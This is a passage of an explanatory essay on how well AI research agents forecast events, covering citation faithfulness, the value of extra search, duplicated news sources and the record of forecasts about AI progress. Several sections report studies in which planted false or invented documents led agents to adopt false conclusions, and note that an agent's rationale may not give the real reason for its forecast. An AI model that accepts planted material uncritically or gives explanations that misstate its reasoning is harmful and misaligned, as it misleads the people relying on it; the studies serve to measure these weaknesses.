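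FutureSearch's agent gave no multiplier for the trial. Suppose a result like this were 80% as likely in a world where infections will halve as in one where they will not, which makes the multiplier 0.8. A forecast of 7% has odds of 0.07/0.93 = 0.0753. Dividing by 0.8 to remove the trial's effect gives odds of 0.0941, or a probability of 8.6%. With a multiplier of 0.95, the forecast without the trial would be 7.3%. Even a serious error about this trial would therefore have changed the forecast by only one or two percentage points, about the difference between FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8%.

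A reader with limited time should first check the claims that could change the forecast most. Here, one might be the project's own timetable for commercial products. If the agent had misread it and products were due in two years instead of five to seven, the probability might be much higher. Random checks are better for estimating how often an agent cites badly, but they may miss the few claims a forecast depends on.

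Even an important and accurate claim may have played no part in producing the forecast. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the source to write the claim. A model might write a claim from memory and then attach a page that happens to support it. It might also settle on a probability first and collect reasons afterwards. Readers can't rule out either possibility by checking the cited page.

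No published study seems to have checked, claim by claim, whether the citations in deep-research agents' forecasts support what the agents wrote, though some have come close. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had an AI judge rate forecasters' explanations from 1 to 5 on their use of sources and evidence, among other qualities. On 170 events, its ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.42 points. If most explanations receive similar ratings, a judge could match people this closely without telling good explanations from bad ones. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scored agents' evidence and reasoning separately from their accuracy. Some forecasts were correct even though the agent had no valid evidence from before the forecast date, and others were wrong even though it had found the relevant sources.

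An audit of forecasts would need to record whether each cited page supports its claim and how much the probability changes when the agent cannot see that page. Sarfati and colleagues measured the second for the small Eternis model by removing one news article at a time from its prompt. This would be harder with an agent, because it may search for another page with the same information.

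## Does more research make the forecast better?

Current information usually helps a forecast, because a model may otherwise have no information about events after its training. But the hundredth source may add much less than the first, or nothing, so the 212 sources behind the 7% forecast about colds may not have made it much better informed than a shorter list would have.

### What search adds

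In the live test of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score more than three times worse. *FINDEEPFORECAST* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems, including commercial deep-research products, on 1,394 financial questions. The systems received new questions every week for ten weeks from late October 2025. About three quarters of the questions asked for a figure that a company or government was about to publish, such as Apple's quarterly earnings per share or the UK's inflation rate. The rest asked whether an event would happen, such as China announcing new export controls on critical minerals. A forecast figure counted as correct if it fell within a fixed margin of the true value, usually 1% or 5%.

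| System | All questions | Yes-or-no questions | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 25.0% | 67.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 with search | 36.0% | 76.3% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 20.8% | 71.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.0% | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Perplexity deep research | 39.4% | 79.2% | 25.5% |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 39.5% | 78.9% | 25.2% |

Search raised GPT-5's score by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by 14. Deep research added much less. OpenAI's agent scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5 with search. Its lead over Gemini may be smaller than the table suggests, because Gemini's results on the two types of question imply an overall score of 36.9%, not 35.0%. On yes-or-no questions, the agent led Gemini by only 0.6 points, which could easily be luck with 375 questions. The extra research seems to have helped mainly on questions that ask for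 a number. A better model is unlikely to explain the agent's lead, because the agent used an older model than GPT-5.

Analysts publish estimates for many company results, so some of the benefit of search may come from finding their forecasts, much like copying a market price. Li and colleagues also counted only right and wrong answers, so their test does not show whether research improves calibration. An agent that gave an event a 51% chance and one that gave it a 99% chance would both answer yes and get the same mark.

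FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week, is harder to interpret. It has four levels of difficulty, and the two open-ended levels make up 70% of the overall score (*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, 2026). A high score therefore doesn't mainly reflect good probabilities. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) found that results also varied noticeably from week to week over four rounds in April and May 2026. An entrant's rank depends on its model and how it combines forecasts as well as on its research, so the rankings cannot show how much the research contributed.

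### One search service or several

In spring 2026, Metaculus tested whether the choice of search service matters by running eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but researched the questions in different ways. The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the one with AskNews averaged 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). AskNews's interval also overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the test was too imprecise to rank the services. No service had a consistent advantage in three earlier seasons either.

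Using more search services seemed to help. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, 39 developers described the bots they had entered in the fall 2025 tournament. The number of search services a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its total score (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Prize winners used an average of 1.75 services, compared with one for the others.

However, using a second search service may not have caused the higher scores. Winners also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the lower half of the winners. A developer who pays for a second search service probably also runs more forecasts and puts more time into fixing bugs. The total score also rewards bots that miss fewer questions. The sample was unusual, since 29 of the 39 developers had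 won prizes, and so small that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.65.

When Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026, the correlation fell to 0.19 among 42 bots (p = 0.23). None of the 33 features it examined was significantly related to the score after a correction for the number of tests. The new interval, about −0.12 to 0.47, is consistent with the earlier result. The spring analysis also used each bot's average score instead of its total, which removes the advantage of answering more questions and may explain part of the fall in the correlation.

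Testing whether a second search service helps would require running identical bots on the same questions with one service and with two. Even a clear benefit would be weak evidence that reading 212 pages instead of 20 improves a forecast, since one service can return hundreds of pages.

### Research or judgment?

An agent can forecast well because it finds better information or because it makes better use of what it finds. Liptay and colleagues separated the two by testing four models on the second Bench to the Future. Each model first did its own research in the archive of saved pages. Each then made forecasts from the same prepared summaries and could not search further.

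The last two columns of the table again show the score with perfect calibration. The first column differs slightly from the agents' scores given earlier because it covers a slightly different set of questions.

| Model | Own research | Prepared summaries | Own research, perfectly calibrated | Summaries, perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.126 | 0.138 |
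| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.130 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.143 |

Claude's lead came from its research. Claude was 0.012 ahead of Gemini when each model did its own searches and 0.012 behind when both used the same summaries. The other three models did about as well with the summaries as with their own research.

Overall scores for GPT-5.4 and Grok stayed similar because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The summaries made both models much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones but worsened their calibration. With perfect calibration, GPT-5.4's score would have improved from 0.141 to 0.130. Liptay and colleagues could not explain why calibration got worse for all four models. The comparison is also imperfect because the summaries came from the live web while the agents searched an archive, so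 the two may have contained different information.

Better instructions helped as much as better research. When Gemini received the summaries with a longer prompt that included forecasting advice, it scored 0.129, about the same as the 0.131 Claude scored with its own research. But the advice did not help Claude when it did its own research.

Some of the worst errors were failures of judgment. Experienced human forecasters reviewed 130 of Claude's poorest forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Claude often misjudged what political and business leaders wanted or whether they would do what they had said. For example, in two runs it gave Brazil's lower house a 30% and a 35% chance of approving a bill on recycling and reuse that had repeatedly been scheduled for a vote but never voted on. FutureSearch's stronger system gave 70%, and the bill passed. More articles about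 the earlier delays would probably not have helped Claude.

Restarting the research often does not help either. The team ran Claude eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these outcomes were probably surprises that no forecaster could have expected. But if Claude misjudged the others, it would probably have made the same mistake after searching again.

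The stronger system's rationales differed most from the single agents' in how much they considered ways the forecast might be wrong. This was one of the three most prominent features in 38% of its rationales, compared with 4–10% for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4.

### Finding the information that matters

*Dr-CiK* tests whether agents can find the facts needed for a forecast. Each of its 279 tasks is to predict how a series of numbers, such as hospital or traffic data, will continue. The answer depends on facts spread across several documents in a collection of more than 10,000. About two thirds of the documents are decoys, which might describe the right event in the wrong year or a similar event in a different place. A research agent searches the collection and writes up its findings, and a separate program uses them to make the forecast.

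The table compares a forecasting program that uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone with MoiraiAgent, a more elaborate system. The score measures how far a set of predicted values is from what happened, so lower is better.

| Information provided | Gemini | MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the numbers | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| The correct background facts | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Findings of OpenAI's Codex | 0.336 | 0.322 |
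| Findings of OpenDR | 0.566 | 0.421 |
| Findings of the Bench to the Future agent | 0.649 | 0.539 |

The correct facts helped a lot, but most of the agents' research made the forecasts worse than no research. Only Codex clearly improved a forecast, and only with MoiraiAgent. Codex found 27.9% of the relevant facts, while the other agents each found less than 5%. On the tasks written by experts, Codex found 26% of the facts about the past but only 16% of those about the period to be forecast, such as planned maintenance.

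Removing the decoys from Codex's findings closed about half the gap between forecasts made with no background and forecasts made with the correct facts. So the agent had found useful information but mixed it with misleading information. The size of the harm may be different on the web. The researchers expect agents to do even worse there, where real sources conflict, but they wrote the decoys specifically to produce wrong forecasts, and the web contains fewer documents designed to do that.

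### Five articles or five copies

Several sources that agree are strong evidence only if they got their information independently. News sites often rewrite the same agency report, and a search engine may return all the versions. An agent that counts each version as new evidence will become far too confident.

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An article on the subject has a 60% chance of suggesting that the event is coming if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Each independent article that suggests the event is coming therefore doubles the odds, so five such articles raise them to 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, a probability of 89%. But if all five are copies of one report, they count as one article, and the odds rise only to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

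An agent usually cannot be sure which case it faces. If c is the chance that all five articles are copies of one report, the five together multiply the odds by

[c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6⁵] / [c × 0.3 + (1 − c) × 0.3⁵]

| Chance that the articles are copies | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 89% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 100% | 2 | 33% |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes most of the effect of the extra articles. Complete agreement is a reason to suspect a common source, because copies always agree, while five independent articles would all be favourable only about 8% of the time even if the event were going to happen.

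Small models don't seem to account for this problem. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested forecasting programs built on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The tests used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Adding invented articles that supported one outcome moved the forecasts towards it, and each additional article moved them further, although the same language model had written them all. Labelling the articles as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site made almost no difference.

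The same programs also did worse with ordinary news than with none. The Brier score rose from 0.159 to 0.250 for one model and from 0.192 to 0.226 for the other. Only 15% of the events happened, so always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.127. The first model's average forecast was 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five. Even balanced articles written for the test raised the average forecast by three to seven percentage points. The models seem to have treated news about a possible event as evidence that it would happen.

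As with GPT-5.4 and Grok, the extra information slightly improved discrimination but worsened calibration. Lu and Zhang avoided part of this harm by having the first model make a separate forecast from each article and taking the median, which improved its score from 0.250 to 0.222.

Larger agents can also accept a false claim from a single source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed credible-looking but false documents among the material available to two open-source research agents and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The tasks were general research questions, not forecasts. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when one such document was present, compared with none when it was absent. The zero is unsurprising, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same false conclusion by itself.

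Five language models with search had correctly identified all of these documents as misleading when asked to check them. Such models can therefore catch the falsehoods, but the agents often did not check while writing a long report. Instructions to verify claims reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Adding more false documents had little further effect in this study, while in Lu and Zhang's study each one moved the forecast further. The difference may come from what the researchers measured. One document can be enough to make a report endorse a claim, but a probability can keep rising as more articles appear to confirm it.

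### Does the rationale explain the number?

A rationale may leave out something that affected the forecast or include something that did not. The agent's rationale for its Nigerian strike forecast left out the union's plan to meet again. The plan may have had no effect on the forecast, or it may have lowered it slightly. One way to find out would be to run the agent many times with the plan in the articles and many times without it.

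Agents can also lose information before they write their rationales. In *Dr-CiK*, even agents that had found the right documents sometimes summarised them without important figures or words that showed how certain a statement was. If an agent records "may begin in March" as "begins in March" in its notes, its rationale can match the notes and still misrepresent the source.

Rationales are sometimes accurate. In the examples Lu and Zhang describe, the models said they changed their forecasts because of the invented articles, and those articles had caused the change. But removing an article sometimes changed the small Eternis model's probability without a matching change in its explanation. A reader who sees only one rationale cannot tell whether it gives the real reason for the forecast.

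A long source list is some evidence that the agent searched widely and did not miss obvious news. It does not show how many of the pages the agent read in full, how many were independent of each other, or how many affected the probability. The tests with different limits on tool calls suggested that more research can make the citations worse.

Checking an important claim therefore includes tracing it to its original source. In the forecast about colds, if fifty of the 212 sources repeated the project's own timetable for commercial products, they would still provide only one estimate.

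## The record on technology and AI progress

Forecasters with good records on elections, strikes and prices have done less well on technology. They greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how fast clean hydrogen and carbon capture would. Most of the evidence is about human forecasters, because few technology forecasts by AI forecasters have been scored.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

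In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions, some of them running to 2100, about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve.

The table shows the probability each group assigned to each of four AI results that later occurred. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension. The fourth result is the gold-medal score that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

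| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the four always happened together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest figure in the column. Faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four, so the table is closer to showing one large miss than four separate ones.

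The same people made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

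Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

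The institute also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, so it compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. More accurate forecasters were not consistently more optimistic or more pessimistic, so the institute could not use short-term accuracy to settle the disagreement about those risks.

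Superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a smaller series of contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated AI benchmark results by the widest margin, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

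Experts have not always underestimated AI progress. An earlier survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. About six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers and judged them "just right" overall.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the 421 responses. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

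| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
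| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants' forecasts were close on three benchmarks, somewhat low on OSWorld and far too low on Cybench. Four of the five results were above the median forecast. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below it, at least four would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time, so this is no real evidence that the participants tend to underestimate progress.

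Some participants had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. About two thirds of the participants answered after the announcement, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A participant who then forecast 40% on FrontierMath was predicting a rise of 16 points, while the same forecast before the announcement meant a rise of 38.

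The forecasts of revenue were much too low and those of public attention much too high. Participants also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the ratings were independent, these forecasts implied about a 12% chance of that, so the result is only weak evidence of a bias.

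Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over a year as those who expected them later, so their accuracy did not show which long-range view was right. The same was true in the 2022 tournament.

### Forecasts by AI systems

The first study of AI forecasts about AI itself, *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It asked 16 leading models of July 2024 how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to exist by late 2030. The prompt defined AGI as AI that can learn and apply intelligence across a wide range of tasks at a human level, and it listed specific conditions, including one that involved winning a journalism prize. The answers ranged from 3% for Reka-Core to 47.6% for GPT-4o, with a median of 12.5%.

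Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so Davide and colleagues had the models grade one another's answers. The grades were fairly consistent, but similar models may share the same idea of a good argument. The team also noted that the median forecast was close to a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. But the two forecasts have different deadlines, and a forecaster who agrees with experts will share any bias they have. The team then weighted the models to bring the combined forecast closer to the experts', which would carry over more of that bias.

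The range of answers is more informative. If two models give the same event probabilities of 3% and 47.6%, at least one must be badly wrong, and a user who asked only one model would not have known how much the others differed.

Newer agents have also given long-range forecasts that nobody can score, such as the 7% and 8.8% for colds. For Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked the same two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's agent put the probability at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range where these systems are probably good. He may be right, but readers who reject only the forecasts they dislike will learn little from these systems.

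In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored AI systems on predictions about the future of science but did not ask for probabilities. They collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and set seven tasks, such as predicting who would write a paper together, how often others would cite it within a year, and which topics would grow.

In one task, a model receives the titles and summaries of the main earlier works that a future paper builds on, and must write that paper's title and summary. A language model then rates how close the result is to the real paper, from 1 to 10. A random paper from the same field scored 1.27, and a random pick from the earlier works scored 4.31. GPT-5 scored 5.64, and a GPT-5 agent that could search the older literature scored 5.86.

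The agent sometimes came very close. One real paper showed that a model's internal activity reveals whether a question has an answer, and the agent proposed nearly the same method, scoring 9 out of 10. But the earlier works gave the agent a large hint, since a real forecaster would not know which papers someone will combine. GPT-5 also rated the proposals, so it may have favoured its own style. Access to search added only 0.22 points.

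Ajith and colleagues also combined several of their models to simulate a year of research. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than real papers from the same period. A forecaster with the same bias would predict small advances in a field well but miss surprising ones.

Neither the cancer-trial audit nor the 2026 study that found models overconfident about dates provides a calibration curve for research agents' technology forecasts made several years ahead.

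### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Only one had been solved by 2025. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

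Alexander wrote in November that top human and AI forecasters had said "earlier this summer" that there was only a 5% chance of this happening in 2026. He gave this as an example of how forecasters underestimate AI every year. He does not name the forecasters or link to a question, so it is unclear how many people or agents gave the 5% estimate, or what would have counted as a solution.

Other forecasts of the same kind are easier to trace. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI through its LEAP panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a Millennium question to 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. The table compares their answer with three others.

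| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus users, before the proof | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 |
| LEAP panel, 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help, and the Clay institute accepts the solution | About 20% by 2030 |
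| Alexander's unnamed forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

These are different questions, and the wording can matter more than the mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered LEAP's version. He found that the Clay institute accepts a solution only if mathematicians generally agree that it is right at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

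The 2% forecast will probably get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved a problem in 2026. Someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule, and so forecast 90% for 2027, would score 0.81. Even the 2030 version of the question could resolve as no, because the Clay institute took seven years to recognise the solution of the first problem. In December 2026, Daily Baltic reported that nobody had claimed the new prizes and that OpenAI did not plan to seek one.

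Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to have worked independently. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents without contributing as subject experts, so whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether that counts as independent work.

The forecasters who gave 5% were also less sceptical than that figure suggests. If they gave it in the middle of 2026, it covered only about six months. The same chance in every half-year would give a probability of 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, by the end of 2030. That is almost double the LEAP panel's median of a year earlier and close to Mayland's 40%.

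### Can a 5% forecast be wrong?

A single outcome cannot refute a 5% forecast, just as it could not refute the 7% forecast for colds. Still, when an unlikely event happens, readers should trust the forecasts somewhat less, and how much less depends on how the example was found. Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasts about AI.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that some forecasters are calibrated about AI. The reader thinks that if they are not, 25% of the AI events they put at 5% will happen. The reader picks one of these forecasts in advance, and the event happens. The chance that the forecasters are calibrated falls to

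(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 44%

Now suppose somebody looks back over ten independent 5% forecasts and reports that at least one of the events happened. That would be true 40% of the time for calibrated forecasters and 94% of the time for the others, so the reader's confidence falls only from 80% to 63%. Alexander's example is closer to the second case, because it became an example only after the proof appeared.

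A fair test needs a list of questions fixed in advance, with every result counted. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey both meet this standard. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for a set of 111 AI questions on Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy reported that 69 had resolved by June 2023. But its analysis mostly scored the crowd's forecast at the moment each question closed, so it is weak evidence of how well the crowd predicts AI progress years ahead.

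### Todd's list of missed forecasts

Alexander links to a list by the writer Benjamin Todd to show that the 5% was not an isolated case. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. These are people's forecasts, so the list is only indirect evidence about AI agents.

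| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
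| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and, as a member, made the forecasts in the first two rows, which were higher than most of the panel's. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2054 estimate for an open mathematical problem comes from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

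LEAP and the survey fixed their questions before the results were known, so Todd could not have worded them to produce misses. He could still choose which ones to discuss, but he also includes forecasts that proved correct. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Of his own five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low.

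Todd calls his 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 "woefully off", but it may not belong among the misses. If he was answering LEAP's question, the forecast will probably score well because of the two-year rule.

A different selection of forecasts supports the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five. One, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The other four, including the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, had forecast too much too soon. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so this selection was likely to contain overly optimistic forecasts, just as a list of surprising breakthroughs is likely to contain overly cautious ones.

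A forecast can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the team behind it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

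Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete also depend on the measure used. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An agent might predict a benchmark well and still be far too optimistic about useful work, or the reverse.

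### Overconfidence or a bias towards slow progress

Overconfidence or a bias towards slow progress could explain a surprising result. Overconfidence produces surprises in both directions, while the bias leads a forecaster to give too little probability to fast outcomes in general. Either fault could produce a 5% forecast that should have been 20%.

Forecasts of likely events can help distinguish overconfidence from a tendency to expect too little progress. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 AI milestones a 90% chance of happening on time. If it is overconfident, fewer than 90 will happen on time, perhaps 75. If it expects too little progress, more than 90 will, perhaps 97. Correcting for overconfidence would lower the 90% forecasts, but an agent that expects too little progress needs to raise them.

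The 2022 tournament points to a bias toward underestimating AI progress, since progress was faster than forecast in all four AI results in the table. The AI Digest benchmarks do not point to this bias, but participants in that survey already believed in rapid progress and many had seen o3's results. The bias may therefore depend on who is forecasting rather than apply to AI questions in general. Whether AI agents share it is still an open question.

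### Why forecasters underestimated AI

One explanation is that good forecasters give too much weight to the status quo. Favoring the status quo helps on most questions, as the success of the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament shows. An agent that learned to forecast from questions about treaties, strikes and elections would learn to favor it too. If the trend implied a 40% chance that AI would pass some test, an agent that gave equal weight to the trend and to no change would forecast 20%.

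But a general preference for the status quo cannot explain the tournament's other results, because the same forecasters expected too much change in hydrogen and carbon capture. Agents don't always lean towards no change either, and several seem to expect too many events to happen before a deadline. Favouring the status quo may still make forecasts less accurate on AI questions in particular. A developer could test this by giving one agent the same AI questions with and without an instruction to favour the status quo.

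Todd's account of his own errors is more specific. In early 2025, AI had recently begun to improve faster, and he did not know whether that would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how fast low benchmark scores grow. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who instead adds two points every six months expects 10%.

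Outdated information is another possible cause, and the revenue question in the AI Digest survey allows a rough test. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. The true year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

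A language model's training data can be out of date in the same way. An agent can correct this by finding the latest result, but if it mistakes last year's record for the current one, its forecast will start from an outdated baseline. Researchers could measure the effect by giving one group of runs a short table of current results and comparing its forecasts with those of runs that do their own research. Current data would not eliminate the error entirely, since participants in the 2022 tournament could look up the latest scores and still underestimated progress.

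Forecasters also have few comparable cases. One Millennium problem has been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. That rate gives about an 18% chance over five years, close to the LEAP panel's 20%. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 22% a year, so the five-year chance could be from under 1% to about 67%. Mayland thought even 4% was too high a starting point, because mathematicians had already worked on many of the problems for decades before 2000.

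That history also covers only human mathematicians. A more relevant clue came in early 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave this remark the most weight, and suggested that other panel members might have missed it or been put off by the Clay rules. An agent that searches widely would probably find such a remark, but it would then have to judge whether a company leader with an interest in the answer was right. Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, but a longer or different period might give another result, as the Ledger's list suggests.

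### Slower technologies

AI benchmark scores can change within weeks of a new model's release. Most other technologies also need factories, permits, customers and money, and medicines need trials and approval too. A forecaster who has learned from AI to expect faster progress than predicted may overestimate how quickly other technologies will advance, as happened with hydrogen.

Mayland expected AI's abilities to improve faster than companies could deploy them. When LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027, the median expert forecast was 7.3% and his was 2.2%. He started from 0.27% in late 2024 and assumed the share would double every year, which gave 17.3% for 2030. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies must expand city by city and deal with regulators in each. These forecasts have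 not resolved, and his caution may prove as mistaken as the caution about mathematics.

Skill at predicting what AI can do may not extend to predicting its effects on society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical predictions in an older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Similarly, the AI Digest participants' forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too high on public concern.

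A single correction for "technology" would therefore be unsafe, because opposite errors on AI and energy could cancel out in the fitting.

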